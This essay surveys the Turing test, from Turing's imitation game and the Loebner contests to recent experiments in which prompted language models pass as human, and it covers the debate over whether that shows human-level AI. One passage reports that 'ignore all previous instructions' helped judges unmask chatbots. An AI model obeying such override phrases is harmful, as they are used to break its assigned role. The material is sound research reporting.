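# The Turing test and the ordinary judge as a standard for human-level AI

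## What Turing proposed and how contests applied it, 1950 to 2019

The Turing test is a way of judging a machine by its conversation. A person types questions to unseen partners and tries to work out from the answers which is human and which is a computer. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. For decades, philosophers argued about the test, and programs written by amateurs failed it. Large language models have since passed a standard version in experiments by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, and the argument is now about whether fooling ordinary questioners amounts to human-level AI. The later contests did not measure quite what Turing had proposed.

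### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a parlour game played entirely by people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can say the same. Both type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice.

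A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. The machine meets this criterion if the interrogator's error rate is at least as high with the machine as with a man. Turing gave no figure for either rate. The rate with a man depends on how well men can pose as women, and somebody would have to measure it.

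Some readers have concluded that the computer must also pose as a woman, but the philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, thinks this unlikely because Turing later has a man play B. Copeland reads the man-woman game as setting the score that the machine has to match. The usual modern version, a three-party test, drops that game. The interrogator questions two witnesses, one human and one machine, and has to pick the human. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so if interrogators pick the machine as the human in 50% of games, they cannot tell it from the person.

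The 1950 paper also describes a two-party form of the game, in which the interrogator questions a single witness and decides whether it is human or machine. Turing remarked that the game without player B was already in use as the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Results from this form are harder to interpret because a trusting judge can call every witness human. A machine's score means little unless it is compared with how often the same judges called real people human.

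### A prediction that became a pass mark

Some pages after stating the criterion, Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He added that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He presented both as conjectures that could suggest useful lines of research.

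In the notation above, Turing forecast that *e*₂ would reach 30% by about the year 2000. That rate would satisfy his criterion only if men posing as women fooled interrogators no more than 30% of the time. The computer scientist Jim Gray made roughly this assumption in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). He said that in practice the judge in the man-woman game seems to be right about 70% of the time, and that a computer passes if it can fool the judge 30% of the time. He cited no measurement for the 70% figure. Without one, the 30% pass mark has no basis in the 1950 paper, but contest organisers came to apply it as though Turing had set it.

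Turing described the test differently two years later in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In this version a jury replaces the lone interrogator. Its members judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness really is a man, so they cannot safely answer "machine" every time. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing again gives no percentage.

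The members of the jury should also "not be expert about machines", which repeats Turing's 1950 choice of an average interrogator. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) offers two reasons for this choice. The first is that experts would be biased against the machine. Turing observed in a 1948 report that whether we call a thing intelligent depends on our own training as much as on the thing, and that a person who can predict its behaviour has "little temptation to imagine intelligence". The second is that ordinary judges would register a change in how the public sees machines, which specialists might be too close to the subject to notice. Turing's own words support the first reason, but the second is more of an inference. He placed his forecast about public opinion beside his forecast about the average interrogator, but did not say that one was meant to measure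 the other.

In the 1952 broadcast, Newman also raised the case of a machine facing the judges with "no questions barred", and Turing thought it would be at least 100 years, so no earlier than 2052, before one stood any chance. This estimate is seldom quoted alongside his famous one, which was that machines would succeed in five-minute tests with an average interrogator at about the turn of the century. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot draws attention to the later date in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, against the common belief that he expected machines to pass around the year 2000.

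Most versions of the test involve two ordinary people: a judge, and a human witness with whom the judge compares the machine. Turing's sample answers suggest a witness of no great accomplishment, who declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge ("I never could write poetry") and gets a sum wrong. A sharper judge notices smaller departures from human behaviour, while a more accomplished witness changes what the machine has to resemble. An organiser could use an expert in either role and an ordinary person in the other.

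### ELIZA and the first Loebner contest

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out trigger words, repeated the user's sentences with the pronouns changed, and occasionally added a stock phrase. People found it surprisingly convincing, and the tendency to see a mind behind such a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum called his experiment a "striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves thinks this is where the test went wrong, and argues that Turing would have barred any machine that engineers had built specifically to pass. A 1951 lecture lends this some support, since Turing there called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grows into a form its makers intended beforehand. But the 1950 paper imagines a machine "programmed for playing the game"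 that makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in the 1952 broadcast Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". Although he hoped for a machine that learns, the rules he stated do not exclude one built specifically to pass.

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, endowed an annual Turing test contest, first held at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber served as a referee, and his *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) gives a detailed and unflattering account. The prize committee recruited the ten judges and the human witnesses through a newspaper advertisement that required little more than typing skills, and it chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Because no program of the time had a chance at the full test, the committee restricted it. Each witness, human or program, conversed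 on only one topic, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Equipment failures then removed two of the four human witnesses and cut the time with each witness from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people. On average both humans ranked above all six programs, but five of the ten judges placed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Its declared topic was "whimsical conversation", so even its nonsense was on topic. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare, which shows that an ordinary judge who expects an ordinary witness can mark a person down for being unusually good at something.

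Shieber objected that the ban on trickery removed the questions that expose a weak program. When he asked Weintraub how to unmask the winner, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later, and then asking the same question many times, but the rules forbade both. Shieber also objected to the scoring. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdowns exactly two were, so a judge who mistook a human for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a human to reach two. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases.

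The larger complaint was that the contest rewarded the wrong work. Shieber imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next round, everybody else builds bigger springs, and nobody has time to invent the wing. Shieber would have preferred that experts award a prize for promising research.

In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner replied that his main purpose had been to develop the test itself, which scholars had discussed for decades but no one had formally tried. On the objection about springs, he wrote that he had insisted on an annual award so that entrants could pursue long-term goals and still find a prize available. He added that an early effort to fly with springs might have led to better springs and more comfortable coaches, citing Mozart's complaint of a sore backside after his coach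 ride to Vienna in 1781.

Loebner has a fair case on the first point, since running the test exposed problems with scoring, topics and the choice of witnesses that discussion had not addressed. On the second, the evidence supports Shieber. Weintraub won four of the first five contests, and one chatbot, Steve Worswick's Mitsuku, won five times between 2013 and 2019. Entrants kept using ELIZA's methods, and the language models that finally passed came from machine-learning research outside the contest. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was annoyed enough by the contest to offer a prize to anyone who could stop it, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

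### The later contests

The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, but never settled who should judge or for how long. The 2006 panel consisted of a professor of cybernetics, a professor of AI, a barrister and a journalist. The judges included the AI researchers Roger Schank and Noel Sharkey in 2013 and the television presenter James May in 2014. Judges had five minutes with each witness in 2003. They had more than twenty minutes with each human-machine pair from 2004 to 2007, five in 2008 and 2009, and twenty-five from 2010. These changes make it hard to compare a program's scores from different years.

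The best-known result of those years came in 2008, under the shortest format, when a program called Elbot persuaded 3 of its 12 judges (25%) that it was the human. One more judge would have put it past the supposed pass mark. Each judge had five minutes to divide between two witnesses, so could ask each only a few questions. Loebner had also promised two larger prizes: $25,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person and that could convince them the real person was the program, and $100,000 for one that could also cope with images and sound. Nobody ever won either. The final contest, in 2019, had no human witnesses. Members of the public chatted with what they knew were programs and voted for the ones they liked.

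### Eugene Goostman

The University of Reading applied the 30% mark at a competition it held at the Royal Society in London on June 7, 2014. The winner, Eugene Goostman, was a chatbot that three programmers had first built in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It presented itself as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig. The persona gave judges a reason to forgive bad grammar and gaps in knowledge, and the chatbot's habit of changing the subject also helped hide its weaknesses. When asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4", suggested three, and asked the questioner about his job.

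Ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, took the program for human after five-minute chats. The organisers declared a pass because the rule, as described in Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), required a program to fool judges more than 30% of the time. The University of Reading's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called it the first pass ever. Kevin Warwick, who ran the event, defended the claim by saying that the conversations were unrestricted and that there had been more simultaneous comparisons than in any earlier contest.

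Copeland raised the deepest objection in HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, arguing that the organisers had mistaken Turing's prediction about the year 2000 for his criterion for passing. Shieber similarly argued in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that the prediction concerns a much easier test than the full one, and that ELIZA could arguably have met it decades before. Weintraub's program had already passed by the 30% rule in 1991, when it fooled half of its judges. He advertised it as the first to pass the Turing test until the prize committee threatened to sue.

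Other critics asked for more than Turing had. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, a post on a University of Southampton blog, holds that a machine must be indistinguishable from a real pen-pal over a lifetime, and cites Turing's remark that a statistical survey would be absurd. But that remark was about polling people on how they use the word "think" to settle its meaning. For the test itself, Turing suggested using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. The persona does not break his rules either, since the tricks he allowed in 1952 would cover pretending to be a foreigner.

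With so few judges, ten successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 51%. If one of the ten judges the program convinced had voted the other way, it would have scored exactly 30% and missed the mark. The judges may not have been average either, since they included a professor of AI, a member of the House of Lords and an actor from the comedy series *Red Dwarf*.

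## The case that fooling ordinary people counts as human-level

Critics of the Eugene Goostman result mostly disputed whether the program had passed, which leaves open what a pass with ordinary judges and a fair count would show. Turing's case for taking such a pass seriously rests on how people judge one another. Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied in 1950 that, on this view, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same holds for other people. We can't observe other people's thoughts, so we keep to what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks" and judge how clever people are by what they say and do. If a machine's conversation gives us the same evidence, we need a reason from outside the conversation to judge the machine differently.

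Under this argument, an ordinary judge is enough. People credit colleagues and strangers with intelligence every day without training in detecting it, so requiring a machine to satisfy a specialist would hold it to a standard we don't apply to each other.

Jones and Bergen (2026) add a practical argument in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of narrow questions, and a high score may reflect memorised answers. The Turing test is much harder to prepare for because an interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on weak replies. Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. That matters for customer service and fraud, whatever the test shows about intelligence. However, the system only has to pass as a stranger.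 In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) have begun to test the harder task of imitating a particular individual to that individual's friends.

### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen of the experiments) published a comment in *Nature* titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" They answered yes, using a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Like Turing, they point out that we judge other people's understanding by what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and colleagues see no reason to treat machines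 differently.

Chen and colleagues also use evidence beyond the Turing test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence in their comment. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had reached the first two. A reader could therefore accept their conclusion because of the olympiad medals and still think that fooling a stranger for five minutes proves little.

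In much of the comment, Chen and colleagues reject requirements that people themselves don't meet. They argue that a model's inventions should not disqualify it, because all humans make errors and humans have false memories. They also argue that intelligence does not require movement, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor, they say, does it require goals of one's own. An Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately but only when asked would still count as intelligent. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that they define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it anthropocentric bias to ask for human motor skills. The words "almost all" in their definition allow some exceptions, but Story is right that they apply the human standard selectively.

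Most of the published replies attack the inference from behaviour to intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates what intelligence is from how we find out that something has it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in the discussion at Daily Nous. He argued that when a person answers well, part of our evidence is that we know a human brain produced the answer. He compared this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have spent years making things that only look like apples. He also used the old example of a giant look-up table, which could produce the right answers without any intelligence.

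This is the best reply, because it accepts that we judge people by their conduct but denies that we can therefore judge machines the same way. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so it is reasonable to scrutinise humanlike text from one. Maudlin's fruit example shows that Turing's argument needs a further premise, that the origin of the behaviour makes no difference, and Maudlin rejects that premise. The example does not show that the models lack intelligence.

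In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes when only the human mind is one. He writes that we have no rival explanation for human cognitive behaviour, while predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) sufficiently explains a model's. But knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's standard also implies that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people's behaviour would no longer be evidence of intelligence either, unless we exempt humans by definition.

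In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to the evidence as well as the inference. They think success on benchmarks, including the Turing test, is a poor sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They cite an experiment in which language models often matched people's final ratings of news sources but gave confident verdicts where people held back for lack of evidence. They also argue that systems have passed the Turing test by exploiting "the gullibility of non-expert evaluators", and give Eugene Goostman as their example. Experiments can check whether gullibility also explains the newer results.

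### The two-party tests of 2023 and 2024

The first big trial of language models was "Human or Not?", an online game that the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched in 2023. More than 1.5 million people played it within a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with one partner, either another player or a language model, and had 20 seconds to write each message (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023, *Human or Not?*). The models played characters with names, jobs and home towns. They made spelling mistakes, paused as if typing, and sometimes left the chat after an offensive message.

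Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games. They judged their partner to be human in 73% of games with a person and 40% of games with a bot. The true gap may be wider, since many players pretended to be bots for fun, which must have lowered the human score. Looking for typos was a poor strategy. In about 26,000 conversations with bots that included a remark about spelling, players identified the bot only 54.7% of the time.

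Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, set up a stricter version on a public website, in which an interrogator questioned the other party for up to five minutes. They tried OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 with many prompts. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst. The best prompt described a sassy young person who types in lower case, is bad at maths and doesn't mind admitting ignorance. Interrogators judged real people human 66% of the time, and ELIZA 22%.

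Jones and Bergen (2024) reported a later controlled experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and had each play one game. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

The 54% for GPT-4 comes from a two-party test. Each interrogator questioned one witness at a time, so the figure is not a win rate against humans, and the paper's title overstates the result. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. With equal numbers of GPT-4 and human witnesses, they would have been right about 57% of the time (the average of 46% on GPT-4 and 67% on people). People could easily mistake GPT-4 for a human, but as a group they could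 still tell the two apart slightly better than by guessing. Jones and Bergen later drew this distinction themselves and gave it as a reason for moving to Turing's three-party form.

### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen released that experiment as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, in March 2025, and PNAS published it in May 2026 with a longer test added. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, so ordinary people filled both roles. The interrogator saw both chats on a split screen and had at most five minutes before giving a verdict. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

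The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. All the language models received a short prompt explaining that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included the rules and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received a persona prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt and these two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

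ELIZA was there to check on the judges. A win rate of 50% could mean that a machine is a perfect mimic, but it could also mean that bored participants are clicking at random, and in that case ELIZA would score 50% too. These are the win rates:

| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
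| LLaMa-3.1, short prompt only | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt only | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt only | 17% | 25% | 21% |

How many of these systems passed depends on the pass mark. At 30%, the figure that contest organisers took from Turing's forecast, four of the six pass on the combined results, including both models without a persona. But 30% is a weak standard, because ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games against online workers and would have reached it with two more wins.

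If the threshold is a 50% win rate, only the two models with the persona prompt pass on the combined results. Jones and Bergen used a statistical version of this threshold, in which a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50% in an experiment where ELIZA's is. By that rule, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona also passed among the students, though it won only 49 of 108 games (45%). The rule is rather generous when there are few games. LLaMa's result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, and GPT-4.5 without a persona counts as indistinguishable from people among online workers with 32 wins in 76 games.

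A machine needs a win rate significantly above 50% to beat the human witnesses. GPT-4.5 with the persona achieved this in both groups, winning 185 of 254 games in total, so its pass does not depend on the generous rule. LLaMa-3.1 with the persona achieved it only among online workers.

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, barely significantly more than half, and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%. ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA each scored roughly ten points lower than they had with online workers in the five-minute games. Either drop could be chance, but together they are weak evidence that extra time helps the judge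 a little. Even with the extra time, interrogators could not reliably pick out the human when the other witness was a language model.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined questions about sonnets, chess and arithmetic. In 61% of the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk, asking what the witness did for a living or had been up to that day. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and whether the witness was human in 19%. They asked questions of knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

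The questions interrogators asked most often were not the most effective. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences, perhaps because the models' training data contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for getting a chatbot to drop its role. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Still, the results seem to support the advice Weintraub gave Shieber in 1991 to type gibberish at the machine.

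The reasons interrogators gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's writing style (27% of reasons) and the flow of the conversation (23%). One interrogator who was 87% sure that GPT-4.5 was the person wrote that it "had human vibes", while the actual person "had human imitation vibes". Verdicts tended to be right when the interrogator had noticed how directly a witness handled questions. They also tended to be right when the interrogator had picked the witness who didn't know something, which now suggests a human because a language model has to hide most of what it knows to pass as one.

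Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest that the judges were gullible. Judges picked ELIZA over the human in about a quarter of its games, so some of them clearly judged badly. But the transcripts show that several chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI, so simple trust doesn't fully describe their mistakes. Gullibility also can't explain why GPT-4.5 won more than half its games. An interrogator who believes everybody finds both witnesses convincing and has to guess between them, which moves a machine's win rate towards 50% but not above it.

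Interrogators who said they knew more about language models were slightly more accurate in the 2023 study, but Jones and Bergen found no such effect in the 2024 study or in any of the three-party games. The students did outperform the online workers. They could ask about campus life and current slang, which gave them common ground with the human witness, but they also did better with nearly every other kind of question.

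### Whether the prompt did the work

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. A sceptic can argue that the researchers deserve the credit for passing the test, because the model only followed their directions.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model without any would fail trivially, by admitting it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt, and Jones and Bergen doubt that this would change anyone's conclusion. They respond to the charge that slang and lower-case letters are mere tricks by pointing out that the machine always competes against a real person, so it can't win most of its games on style alone, even though bad style can lose it a game.

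The first reply is only partly convincing. The short prompt already told the model to pass as human, so its failures can't be explained by the lack of that instruction. The model lacked an idea of how to seem human to these judges, and people supplied it. For the two-party experiment of 2024, Jones and Bergen had refined their prompt by reading transcripts and verdicts from earlier games, and it told GPT-4 not to appear too knowledgeable. Working out what a stranger expects of a person is a fair example of the social intelligence that the test is supposed to demand, and the researchers did part of that work. They concede that even very capable models cannot easily infer which behaviour looks human.

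The point is a weak objection to substitutability, however, because anyone who wants a machine to pose as a person can write a prompt, and the person at the other end is just as deceived.

### A test of humanlikeness

A win rate of 73% is odd if the aim is to be indistinguishable from a person, since a perfect imitation would win half the time. Interrogators evidently saw some difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses, and took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen say this is because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave. A machine can fit an interrogator's idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, and that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

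Jones and Bergen's own conclusion is more modest than the title of their preprint. They suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and measures intelligence only to the extent that a lack of it would give the machine away. In 1950 it would have done so at once, so it made sense to ask a question about chess. Now that machines do well at chess and mathematics, judges look for personality and tone instead, and what counts as humanlike may shift again as people get used to chatbots. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* comment, makes a related complaint that "human-level intelligence" covers so many different abilities that a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Jones and Bergen do not think that any single test of intelligence could be decisive, and they would use the Turing test alongside benchmarks as one more kind of evidence.

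## The case for expert judges and longer tests

If the Turing test measures how human a machine seems to its judges, its difficulty depends on who the judges are and how long they have. Some people therefore accept the test but not the way Jones and Bergen ran it. They think five minutes with a student or an online worker is too easy a test, and that a machine should have to convince a judge who knows what to ask and has time to ask it.

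The complaint about judges is old. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson imagined a game in which the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to say who stepped on it. A box of rocks with an electric eye could play this game as well as a person, which shows how little it can take to fool somebody. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that Turing specified almost nothing about the judge, although the result depends heavily on how clever and well informed the judge is. A passing score therefore doesn't show whether the machine was good or the judge was bad.

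Defenders of the recent experiments usually reply that the judges were not simply gullible, since those recruited by Jones and Bergen picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over the human in only 23% of games. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue instead that if nearly a quarter of verdicts favour such an old program, something is wrong with the set-up. They complain that participants switched between judging and being judged, took no quiz on the instructions, earned no bonus for a right answer, and became less accurate as the rounds went on.

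The ELIZA check is easy for judges to pass. A judge who rejects ELIZA for its canned replies may still not know which questions would reveal that GPT-4.5 is a machine.

### Two stricter standards

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, took the other side in *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002), with $20,000 at stake for charity. He expected machines to fail because they would not understand subtle human experiences and emotions.

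*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for a test run by a committee of three, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours overall. The foils may not use AI, but both they and the computer may invent a life story.

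To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. The second condition is demanding, because even a computer that the judges couldn't tell apart from the foils would sometimes fail it by chance. The rules also require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must win.

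Two hours is about 48 times as long as each witness could get, on average, in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, where the interrogator had two witnesses to question. The bet's rules are much less strict about who does the judging. They don't require experts, and the committee chooses the judges using its "best judgment".

The bet is still open in late 2026, and nobody appears to have held a session under its rules. In November 2025, bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance of a pass before the deadline at 52% and 55% on two questions listed alongside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Kurzweil has complained of "premature announcements" that a computer has passed, but maintains that the test is the right one "with the right rules". He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Ray Kurzweil* that he did not think 15 minutes was enough, so the longer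 games that Jones and Bergen added would not satisfy him either.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses another strict version as one condition in a question about when the first general AI system will appear. The wording, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, requires a system that can "reliably pass" a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can send text, images and audio. "Adversarial" means that the judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions, to favour the human participants and to try to unmask the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The condition doesn't specify a number of judges or a pass mark.

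A separate Metaculus question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" test, does have a pass mark, but it is low. At least half the judges must rate the machine more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans and one machine, the machine would pass if half the judges named one of the humans as the impostor. It could therefore pass even if the judges correctly identified it half the time, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected from guessing.

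The question about general AI is also unresolved. In early 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and Manifold's question of the same name, which copies the criteria, was still open in April 2026. This is little evidence about conversation, because the system must also have general robotic capabilities, and a machine could pass the two-hour test years before it has them.

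### Experiments that changed the rules

Three experiments published in 2025 used stricter rules than the early two-party tests, and in each, judges usually identified the machine. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's instructions closely. They brought participants to the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, put the interrogator in a separate room from the witnesses and set no time limit. Following Turing's remark of 1952, they avoided expert judges by excluding people from the computer science and philosophy departments. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo fooled one of 37 interrogators.

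Temtsin and colleagues also ran the game between a man and a woman that Turing had used as his benchmark. The interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. Turing never supplied this figure, and it is far above the 30% that Jim Gray assumed in 1999. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%. Even so, the result suggests that Turing's criterion is much closer to the 50% win rate in modern experiments than to the 30% that contest organisers adopted.

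Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers reported passes, but their own data give this little support. Half the games with the machine lasted longer than 12 minutes, but the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the few games that ended within five minutes all produced correct verdicts. Time may still matter, since interrogators stopped when they had made up their minds and the easy cases were probably short.

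The machine and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was already an older model, and its instructions were to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical mistakes. GPT-4o, with no persona, lost 79% of its five-minute games against Jones and Bergen's ordinary judges.

Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría tested ChatGPT-4 in ten games over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes. The interrogators identified the machine in nine. Guessing would produce nine right answers out of ten only about 1% of the time, but with so few games, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The interrogators said they recognized the machine because it answered more intelligently than the human. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, objects that the criteria were too rigid and the data too limited to conclude that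 the model fails the test.

Rahimov and colleagues tested the same model under two sets of rules. In the simple version, a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always the machine. In the enhanced version, the worker first passed a quiz on the instructions, then had five minutes with a human and the machine side by side. The worker and the human both earned a bonus if the worker chose correctly. With a prompt telling the model to act human, workers were right in 18 of 41 simple tests (44%) and 22 of 31 enhanced ones (71%). Without the prompt, they were right in 28 of 41 (68%) and 27 of 29 (93%).

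Those are large differences, but Rahimov and colleagues changed the time, format, quiz and pay all at once, so the results don't show which change mattered. Some of the improvement probably comes from the format alone, since a judge who trusts everyone gets every simple test wrong but about half of the enhanced ones right. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) compared with 405 billion for the Llama that passed Jones and Bergen's test.

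None of the three experiments used a model as strong as the ones that passed elsewhere. When Jones and Bergen extended their games to 15 minutes, GPT-5 with a persona still won 59% of them, so the failures of GPT-4 and a very small Llama are not enough to support the case for longer tests.

### Passing by a null result

A newer model did well in a slower test in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish speech differs a good deal from the written language. Each of the 36 participants acted as a judge and as a human witness in games with no time limit. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions.

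Segersven and Henttonen also addressed the objection that researchers do the model's work when they write its persona. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. The prompt described a casual Finn between 18 and 35 who forgets details and avoids textbook explanations. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, which removed length as a possible clue.

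Seventeen of the final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen scored a right verdict as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0, so guessing would average 0. They had decided in advance that the model would pass if the average was not significantly different from 0. The average was 0.03, and they declared a pass.

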